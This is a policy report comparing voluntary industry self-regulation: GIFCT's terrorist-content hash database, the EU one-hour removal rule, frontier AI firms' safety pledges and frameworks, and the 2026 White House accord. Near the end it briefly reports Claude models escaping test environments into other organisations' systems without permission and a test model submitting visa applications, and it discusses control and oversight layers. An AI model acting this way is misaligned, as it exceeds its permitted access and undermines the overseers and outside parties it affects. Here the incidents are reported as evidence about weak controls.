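GIFCT began operating as an independent non-profit in 2020, although its founders kept much of the control. Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and YouTube have seats on the board, which provides the operating budget. A human rights assessment in 2021 recommended a broader board, and in late 2025 the members elected Discord and Twitch to it. GIFCT also made membership fees compulsory that year. By November 2026 it was adding another elected seat, and Meta chaired the board (GIFCT, 2026).

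### Who belongs and who uses the database

GIFCT grew from four members in 2017 to 39 at the end of 2025 and 44 by November 2026. Seven members joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. By September 2026, GIFCT's *Membership* page listed Bluesky and Spotify, but not Reddit. GIFCT says its members have more than five billion monthly users combined, so its coverage is high when measured by audience.

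Fewer companies use the database than belong to GIFCT. The report for 2025 named 23 services that were using it or preparing to. Several share an owner, as Facebook and Instagram do, so the 23 belong to about 19 companies. The list did not include TikTok, Snap or Roblox, though they had only recently joined GIFCT. It did not include Telegram either.

X, formerly Twitter, left GIFCT in 2025. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its internal safety work. The other three founders remain on the board, and their parent companies have since made voluntary pledges about AI. X lost access to the members-only shared database but still has its own tools. X's *TERREG Report 2025* describes using hashes to stop people reposting banned material, and still names GIFCT among the organisations that help it identify trends. X faced no penalty for leaving like the threat to insurance that keeps nuclear utilities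 in INPO.

### What members promise

An applicant to GIFCT must publicly prohibit terrorist activity on its service, handle users' reports and appeals, and regularly publish figures on the content it removes. It must also publicly commit to human rights and support civil society groups that oppose extremism. The remaining criterion is a desire to explore new technical tools, which a company can meet by expressing interest in the database. A company can therefore be a full member without checking any uploads against the database.

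These conditions seem to influence applicants. In 2025, six platforms made a public commitment to human rights and three published their first transparency report while working with GIFCT's advisers. GIFCT says its advisers also help existing members keep meeting the criteria.

Compliance with the screening itself is much harder to assess. Members have not promised to remove matching files, so a company that leaves one online has not broken a rule. GIFCT's annual figures cover the hashes in the database, but not how many matches members found or files they removed. The table compares the figures for 2025 with those for 2022.

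| Contents of the database | 2022 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct images | 280,000 | 329,000 |
| Distinct videos | 90,000 | 79,000 |
| Distinct texts | 200 | 200 |

The number of hashes is a poor measure of progress. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, yet the database held about 408,000 distinct items at both the start and the end of the year. Many of the new hashes may have come from altered copies of known files, or members may have removed about as many old items as they added.

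### Whether the list is accurate

Critics object that nobody outside the industry audits the list. Members can comment on one another's entries, but only about 2 per cent of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2025. Nearly all of that feedback supported the original decision. This is mildly reassuring, but members choose which entries to comment on, so the 2 per cent may not be typical.

Some entries may now be impossible to check. Privacy laws limit how long a company can keep the original file, and once it has deleted the file, nobody can tell from the hash what the file contained. Members may remove such hashes, but GIFCT does not say they must.

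GIFCT worked with START, an American research consortium on terrorism, on recommendations to make the database more transparent and accurate, and planned to adopt them during 2025, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. Better rules are useful, but the entries still need an independent check. Propagandists could use a published list to find out which altered copies escape detection, but a confidential audit would avoid that problem. An auditor could take a random sample of recent hashes while the companies still had the files.

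If one company mistakenly adds a lawful file's hash to the database, other companies can end up removing the same file. About three quarters of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour are marked as glorifying terrorist acts, a judgement that can depend on context. The same clip might be propaganda in one post and part of a news report in another, but its hash would be identical.

Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, found that moderation by platforms and authorities can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. GIFCT's original criteria had a similar bias because they covered only groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The wider criteria have partly corrected this. At the end of 2025, hashes from three far-right attacks, in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo, made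 up about 7 per cent of the database, which may also include other far-right material under general labels.

GIFCT's main reply is that a match never removes anything automatically, and that members must let users appeal. Appeals do correct some mistakes. In 2025, X received 4,351 complaints from EU users about its enforcement of its policy on violent and hateful groups, and restored the content in 450 cases, about 10 per cent. X made these decisions under its own policy, and they did not necessarily involve hashes, so they cannot be used to estimate the database's error rate. Users whose posts are removed also may not know that a shared list played a part.

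### Moving to other services

In May 2022 a gunman killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast the attack on Twitch. Kramer (2022) notes in *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* that Twitch stopped the broadcast within two minutes, but copies appeared on other services. GIFCT's members eventually added 46,280 hashes connected with the attack to the shared database. Members could block matching copies on their own services, but not on sites outside the scheme.

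GIFCT's board members say extremists increasingly move between services. Some of their activity has gone to closed or encrypted services, according to *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), a study for WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre.

Partial coverage is still more useful here than in gene synthesis, where a malicious customer needs only one careless provider. Propagandists usually want a large audience, and removing a video from the biggest platforms reduces the number of people who see it, even if it stays on a small site. Removal helps less against a recruiter who wants only a few committed followers and can reach them in a private group.

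GIFCT has responded by recruiting smaller services and looking for other information that members could share, such as web links. It has also prepared a confidentiality agreement to let investigators at different companies exchange more than hashes. In an earlier review of its criteria, GIFCT described hash-sharing as only one part of the solution.

### The European one-hour rule

The European Commission proposed a law on terrorist content in September 2018, less than two years after the companies announced their database. At the European Parliament's request, FRA examined the proposal, identified risks to fundamental rights and suggested more safeguards. The EU adopted the regulation in 2021, and it took effect on 7 June 2022, according to The Brussels Times' *Online terrorist content to be removed within hour under new EU regulation*. The voluntary database came about five and a half years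 before the regulation took effect, but it evidently did not persuade European governments that a law was unnecessary.

Under the regulation, a national authority can order a platform to remove terrorist content or block access to it throughout the EU. The platform must comply within one hour of receiving the order. Authorities issued more than 3,400 orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026), which reports the Commission's evaluation of the law. Up to April 2025, platforms took the content down in 92 per cent of cases.

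Over the same period, authorities sent almost 190,000 referrals, or about 56 for every order. A referral is a request that a platform consider removing content voluntarily. European authorities can issue binding orders but still rely heavily on cooperation, though a platform may cooperate more readily when it knows an order could follow.

The law's one-hour limit does not cover the work done before an order, which WODC found was the main source of delay. Dutch officials search for content by hand, assess whether it is illegal and ask the police whether removal would disrupt an investigation. Platforms obeyed almost all of the roughly 330 Dutch orders in 2024 and 2025 within the deadline. The database is faster for copies of known files, because a hash match can block them before anyone sees them, but both systems depend on somebody finding new material first.

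The Dutch evaluation found no sign that officials were systematically removing lawful content. At least two people normally assess each item. About three quarters of what they flag never leads to an order, because it does not clearly meet the legal definition or is already gone. But nobody had appealed against a Dutch order, so no court had tested the officials' judgement. These findings are also weak evidence about the accuracy of GIFCT's database, where companies make the decisions under their own criteria.

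The law's clearest advantage is that companies cannot opt out. X left GIFCT but still had to obey European removal orders, and reported complying with all 15 it received in 2025. X meets such orders by hiding the content within the EU, so it may still be visible elsewhere. Authorities also struggle to reach providers with no office or representative in the EU, which may include some of the sites extremists move to.

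The regulation can require prevention as well as removal. If an authority finds that a platform is repeatedly exposed to terrorist content, it can order the company to take specific measures against that content. Ireland's media regulator made four such findings in 2024 and 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. The Dutch authority had made none by June 2026, partly because it had no agreed way to judge whether a platform's measures were good enough. The European Commission (2026) has said it will consider revising the regulation in light of its evaluation. InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026) dates the evaluation to 26 November.

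## Frontier AI companies' voluntary commitments and how far they were kept

Google, Meta and Microsoft, which helped found the shared database of terrorist content, were also among the seven companies that made the first set of AI safety promises, at the White House in July 2023. Several more sets followed. In most of these, each company makes the same pledge to a government and carries it out by itself.

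| Instrument | Date | Companies | Main duties | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 to July 2024 | 16 | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | Parallel promises |
| Frontier Model Forum | Founded July 2023 | 4, then 6 from May 2024 | Joint guidance and information sharing | Consortium |
| Company safety frameworks | From September 2023 | 12 by December 2025 | Test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them | Individual policies |
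| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework | Parallel promises |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audit and board oversight | Parallel promises, with regular meetings on standards |

In 2023, frontier AI companies promised the White House that they would run red-team tests, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws and publish what their models can and cannot do (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

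The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

Only the Frontier Model Forum is a consortium. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it as a non-profit association, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes technical reports on safety practice and gives members a way to share information. But each member tests its own models and decides whether to release them, so the Forum doesn't screen anything the way DNA companies screen orders.

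### What the safety frameworks contain

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's framework, for instance, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

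The research organisation METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies that companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
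| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

These counts are based on what companies wrote, so they don't measure how well the companies followed it. The frameworks also cover different dangers. Cohere's covers harms such as insecure computer code and illegal discrimination, while Anthropic's concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

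### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise on red-team tests became three indicators: whether the company tested its models internally, whether outsiders tested them, and whether the tests covered all the risks the commitment listed. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

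A company received a point only if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators.

| Signed | Share of indicators met | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
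| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The paper's text gives Adobe 37 per cent, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50, so the table uses that figure.

Early signatories scored much higher than later ones, and members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the rest. These findings largely overlap, because the Forum's six members were six of the seven early signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored no better than the weakest companies in the September group. Neither signing early nor joining the Forum necessarily caused the higher scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better, and several later signatories did not mainly build models. Apple had only five months between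 signing and the cut-off.

Companies scored very low on their commitment to secure model weights. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The average score is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract but 22.9 per cent in its results section. The lower figure must be right, because none of the other five companies scored above two thirds, which makes an average over 21 per cent impossible.

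Companies also averaged only 34 per cent on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Their highest average, 92 per cent, was for helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies made no models that generate either and mostly got full marks by default. The eight that made such models averaged 84 per cent.

### Why a low score may not mean a broken promise

Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company could protect its model weights very well, disclose nothing about how it did so, and score zero. It might have a good reason not to disclose, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. A signatory also may not be free to release some information about risks, because that information belongs partly to the governments or companies that shared it.

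The low scores on weights are therefore better evidence of secrecy than of poor security. But at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more without endangering themselves.

The method can also overstate compliance. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A company's published account of its testing may be incomplete or flattering, and the researchers had no way to inspect the tests. The scores also do not measure how much the promises changed companies' behavior, since many would have tested their products and advertised their capabilities anyway.

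### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a later period and relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey sent to all nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, weighting the 37 indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

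| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades measure more than whether companies kept their promises, since they also cover military work, privacy and whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which most companies had never promised to do. The institute also accepts that it can't verify company claims and that poor disclosure can look like poor practice. The index is thus a reasonable guide to how the experts compare the companies, but a grade doesn't show what share of its commitments a company kept.

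The index's findings on safety frameworks bear more directly on compliance. Five of the nine companies had published one, and the index concludes that these frameworks "have weak teeth". Many thresholds are not quantitative, so outsiders cannot know in advance which test results would oblige a company to act. It is also often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI's names no decision-maker. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic did best here, with an officer responsible for the framework and provisions for outside review.

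### Pledges missed, weakened or disputed

Compliance with the Seoul commitments was unusually easy to check because signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France in February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted only 12 published frameworks, against 20 signatories. Two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still had none when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in 2026. Both have told the public less about their safety work than the leading American companies, though Z.ai answered the institute's survey and pointed to its compliance with Chinese rules.

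#### Anthropic's third scaling policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. The third version, from February 2026, replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing.

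Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a real problem, much like that of the firm in the invented example that pays to screen while its rivals do not. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the original pledge was valuable because it did not depend on what they did, so it would still apply when competition made it hardest to keep.

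The new policy was weaker in some respects, but the Future of Life Institute credits it with outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and of whether the company follows its own procedures. Anthropic also changed the policy openly, and every framework METR examined allows for revision. The problem is therefore less that Anthropic violated its policy than that the commitment did not last, although someone who had relied on the old promise may see little difference.

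Anthropic's retreat came after a similar change at OpenAI, which in April 2025 added an exception that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce the decision publicly. Given this earlier change, one of the institute's reviewers put too much of the blame on Anthropic by saying its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pause commitments, according to the index. Google DeepMind argues in its framework that its precautions can protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

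In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. All three said that several well-resourced companies, including some in China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to stop first.

#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

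OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined strong cyber skills with the ability to work independently over long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It was confident that it had complied with SB 53, a California law that now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

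OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning. But it wrote the rule, tested the model and then interpreted the rule itself, so its reply can't settle whether it kept the promise as others understood it. An outside auditor could have ruled on the question before the release. The two sides disagreed less about what OpenAI had done than about what it had promised, which shows why precise wording matters for compliance.

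### What companies did do

The frameworks are the clearest achievement. Most of the leading American developers published one before any law required it, which gave critics a definite standard to hold them to. Legal pressure explains some of the later detail, since, according to the index, companies updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

Outside testing has also become common among the leading companies. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine their models. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have established arrangements with outside testers. Developers pay some of these testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testing finished.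 Testing that finishes this late can still protect the public from a bad release, but it cannot prevent earlier harm inside the company.

Evidence on information sharing is more limited. Wang and colleagues found that nine of the 16 companies had shared information with other companies, and that seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum. Their yes-or-no scores don't measure how much members told one another or whether anybody acted on it.

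*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. These disclosures are some evidence of the companies' openness, but also of weaknesses in their controls.

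Some companies have also held models back. Anthropic at first limited Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, to a small group of trusted partners. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was adding 150 organisations. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. Delays like these cost sales, so they are stronger evidence of commitment than a published policy. But they also protect the company from blame for a disaster, and outsiders rarely learn how close the decision was.

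The most striking example of restraint came from two direct competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 December 2026 they issued the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and both brought forward their move to newer encryption standards.

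This is close to the sharing of information about dangerous capabilities that companies committed to in 2023. It also shows that rivals can agree to withhold information when publishing it could help attackers. But Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same cryptography as everyone else, and neither had to give up a product or let the other get ahead. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about whether either would stop developing a profitable model.

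### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. The accord therefore lacks two of the Forum's six members. It covers five of the nine developers in the safety index.

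Each company is to have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

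Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The outside audit would be the biggest change, because the safety index had found little independent review two months earlier. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could turn their separate promises into something more like a consortium.

The accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", although according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies can still decide how far their own oversight extends. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on.

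At first it had no timetable either. The administration's AI task force began work in October and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force took its first action because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates with them.

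| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and announce a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim for a first check on compliance by independent board members |

As of 6 December, neither deadline had arrived and the pledges were still voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has acted, but they require fairly little. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because no date is set for the auditor to finish. The auditors may also start before there is much to audit against, since the minimum standards are due a month later.

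Those standards are internal to each company, so the six could each adopt a different one unless their regular meetings produce a common text. The board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, outsiders can judge the results only if the companies publish them.

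## Which conditions separated the schemes that worked from those that failed

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the only scheme covered so far that signed up its whole industry, inspected every member regularly and had a penalty that members feared. The nanotechnology schemes had none of these, and most faded within a few years. The chemical, gene synthesis and terrorist content schemes have lasted, but their results are uneven or unproven. The table puts the strongest record first.

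| Scheme | Coverage | Compliance | Firms outside | Speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every US nuclear utility | Mostly good, after years of resistance at Peach Bottom | None | Level with the regulator | Since 1979 |
| Responsible Care (US) | About a tenth of firms, most of output | Poor on routine pollution, probably better on accidents | Cut pollution at least as fast as members | Ahead of the law on many practices | Since 1988 |
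| IGSC (gene synthesis) | Said to be 80% of capacity; 10 to 20% of firms | Uneven; tested only on entry | Some screen, most are unknown | Over 15 years ahead | Since 2009 |
| GIFCT (terrorist content) | High by audience; about half of members use the database | Members do not promise to remove matches | Host copies that members block | Over five years ahead | Since 2017, though one founder has left |
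| Nanomaterial reporting | 13 submissions in Britain, 29 submitters in the US | Impossible to verify | Mostly stayed silent, at no cost | Over nine years ahead in the US | About two years |
| Nanotechnology codes | Few documented adopters | Nobody checked | Unknown | No comparable law | Little sign of continued use |

The ranking of the middle three schemes is debatable. We know about some of Responsible Care's disappointing results partly because researchers could measure them. Nobody has published comparable tests of the IGSC or GIFCT, so either scheme might do better or worse.

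### Seven possible explanations

The second table compares the same schemes on seven conditions that might explain their records. The entries are judgements. "Untested" means that no failure has yet been serious enough to show whether outsiders would blame the whole industry.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care | IGSC | GIFCT | Nano reporting | Nano codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms, hard to enter | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
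| One firm's failure harms all | Yes | Yes | Untested | Partly | Untested | Untested |
| Outsiders can check conduct | Yes, but not the public | Yes for pollution | Yes, but rarely do | Barely | No | No |
| Somebody can punish | Yes | Rarely did | Barely | No | No | Only retailers |
| Credible threat of law | Yes | Yes | Weak until about 2020 | Yes | Weak | Weak |
| Low cost of compliance | No, but it pays | For accidents, not pollution | Partly | Yes | Partly | Varied |
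| Agreement on what is dangerous | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Six cases are too few to rank seven conditions by importance. INPO meets nearly all of them and the nanotechnology schemes almost none, so almost any condition could explain the difference in their results. No one knows how these industries would have behaved without a scheme, either.

The table is also biased because it includes only industries that set up a scheme. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had written environmental codes for their members, and most of these represented industries that the public distrusted. The evidence also favours schemes that outsiders can check, because members of an unchecked scheme may behave well without anyone being able to confirm it. Studies with larger samples help with some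 of these problems, but most cover environmental programmes.

### Few firms, shared harm and the threat of law

Nuclear reactor operators need a licence, so INPO's founders knew exactly whom to recruit, but EPA could only guess how many companies worked with nanomaterials. A concentrated industry also gives its largest firms a reason to start a scheme. Nash argues that these firms hold much of the industry's shared reputation and can afford the fixed cost of writing a code.

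Concentration in an industry seems to explain who sets up a scheme much better than whether members keep to it. The main example is the chemical industry, where a few very large companies dominated and started a scheme, but members then cut their toxic releases no faster than other firms. The large internet platforms are also few, yet GIFCT's members have not promised to act on matches.

Shared harm has a similar limit as an incentive. Accidents at one chemical company lowered its rivals' share prices, which gave them all a reason to act. But companies can also repair their reputations through advertising and plant tours, so shared harm did not always give them a reason to cut pollution.

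The size of the harm matters less than whether people blame the whole industry for it. Nash cites a 1998 study that attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to the side effects of medicines. The drug industry still had no plans for a code, because patients could see the benefits of its products and trusted it more than they trusted chemical makers. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the oil industry's main lobby group could still argue publicly that one incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry. Gene synthesis companies have not faced a comparable event.

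The threat of regulation is the condition with the best theoretical support. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, the public has to spend money and effort on a campaign to win a law, and firms can prevent the campaign by improving their conduct first. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 60. If firms voluntarily provide 40 of the benefit, the law would add only 60, so the campaign is no longer worth its cost. If the cost of campaigning falls to 30, firms have to provide 70.

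In this example, a stronger threat produces more self-regulation, but firms always do less than the law would have required. If a campaign would cost more than 100, firms need not do anything. This fits the nanomaterial schemes, where companies ignored a request for data and could see that no rule was coming soon.

The RSPB's review of 161 schemes gives the theory some support. The table shows the schemes' average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

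| Background to the scheme | Average score |
|---|---|
| Threat of regulation | 0.40 |
| Existing regulation or financial incentives | 0.41 |
| Neither, or no information | 0.17 |

On these figures, schemes facing the threat of a rule scored as high as those with an actual rule or subsidy. But RSPB researchers found information about such pressures for only 39 per cent of the schemes and put all the others in the bottom group. They also found that schemes with more published information tended to have higher average scores, so some of the gap may reflect better records rather than better conduct.

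Case studies support the same conclusion. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, note that EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals in its 33/50 programme before it invited companies to cut them voluntarily. Mexican officials tried a voluntary programme for leather tanneries because the state was too weak to enforce a law, but that weakness also undermined the programme. Researchers attribute Chile's greater success with negotiated agreements partly to a relatively strong regulator and partly to clear deadlines, monitoring by trade associations and penalties.

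The threat of regulation isn't enough by itself, since Responsible Care's founders feared regulation and its members still had a poor pollution record. The IGSC survived the years after 2010, even though American officials showed little interest in a mandate. Such a threat may do more to improve members' conduct than to keep a scheme going.

The RSPB advises against relying on voluntary schemes where success depends on nearly every firm taking part and complying, or where the harm could be irreversible. Both conditions apply to gene synthesis and nuclear power. The nuclear industry's scheme did well, but it worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant.

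### Checks and penalties

Checks catch members that break their promises. Gunningham, whose 1994 study followed Responsible Care in Australia, describes them as also solving an "assurance problem". Some firms would willingly do their share if they were confident that their competitors were doing the same. Without that confidence they hold back, even though they never meant to free-ride.

A scheme has to penalize cheating to stop firms that want to free-ride, but firms that lack assurance may only need reliable information about what other firms are doing. The RSPB found that schemes with higher uptake tended to come closer to their targets. The correlation was weak (0.24 across 71 schemes), but it is what one would expect if firms do more when they see others taking part.

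Self-reported results provide poor assurance. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary greenhouse gas registry at the US Department of Energy that let companies choose what to report. Participants reported reductions while their emissions rose.

A check probably works best when its results reach someone who can act on them. Making information public does not guarantee good conduct. Anyone could look up the toxic releases of Responsible Care members, but the programme did not speed up their reductions. INPO's ratings are secret but seem to have had more effect, because the people who saw them included other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator.

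Public data eventually helped to change Responsible Care. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving the programme. King has an obvious interest in that claim, and car makers were also pressing for change. Ford and General Motors announced in 1999 that their main suppliers would need ISO 14001 certificates. Ford then insisted that independent auditors check the chemical companies.

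The case for penalties is stronger. King and Lenox studied the American chemical industry and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Lenox and Nash tested the idea more widely by comparing which of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper joined four trade association programmes. The more polluting firms were more likely to join at least one programme, as adverse selection would produce, but the cleaner firms were more likely to join another.

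According to Lenox, only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox rightly calls this explanation speculative, because the four programmes are in different industries and differ in many other ways. The study also measured who joined, not whether they improved afterwards.

In Nash's account of the chemical trade, the distributors' association was much tougher on its members than the manufacturers' association. The manufacturers' association, which ran Responsible Care, said it had never expelled anyone, although some firms reportedly resigned under pressure. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, suspended several companies in 1992 for missing a self-assessment deadline, and they later complied and rejoined. It ended three memberships in 1995 and nine more after it made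 independent inspections compulsory in 1998.

Chemical distributors accepted a shared inspection because they depended on the manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit the companies that handled their products, so a distributor might face a different inspection from every supplier, and a single shared one was less trouble. A distributor that refused risked losing its suppliers, a much heavier penalty than losing a membership.

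Companies seem to find it easier to police their business partners than themselves. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized members of Responsible Care. The program's effect on their own environmental management varied greatly, but all 16 had begun to audit the firms that transported their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. Buyers have also applied pressure in gene synthesis and among Swiss retailers, though there is less evidence of its effect.

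Even a strict audit can measure the wrong thing. The distributors' inspectors checked whether a company had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals, but not how its workers unloaded trucks. Eighteen manufacturers therefore also paid for inspections of actual practice at sites that handled especially dangerous products. Responsible Care's independent audits after 2005 had the same weakness, which may be why researchers found no clear effect on pollution or accidents. When Nash wrote, nobody had tested whether the distributors' programme had reduced either.

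### Cost and agreement about danger

What members gained from taking part explains the results better than how much the scheme required of them. INPO's inspections are demanding, and the weaker plants then have to pay for repairs and training, but a utility earns more when its reactor runs without interruption. EPA's basic nanomaterial report required far less work, but few companies sent one, and those that did got little more than their names on a website.

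The same reasoning helps explain why Responsible Care may have reduced accidents but not routine pollution. It also suggests why small firms are often reluctant. Gunningham found that small chemical companies in Australia had older equipment, less money to replace it and less of a public reputation to protect.

A scheme can lower the cost of compliance by requiring less, but compliance then achieves less. The RSPB cites large food companies that promised to limit advertising to children. Independent monitors found that the companies kept more than 90 per cent of their commitments. However, the promise typically covered only television programmes where under-12s made up at least 35 to 50 per cent of the audience, and the companies accounted for a fairly small share of packaged food sales.

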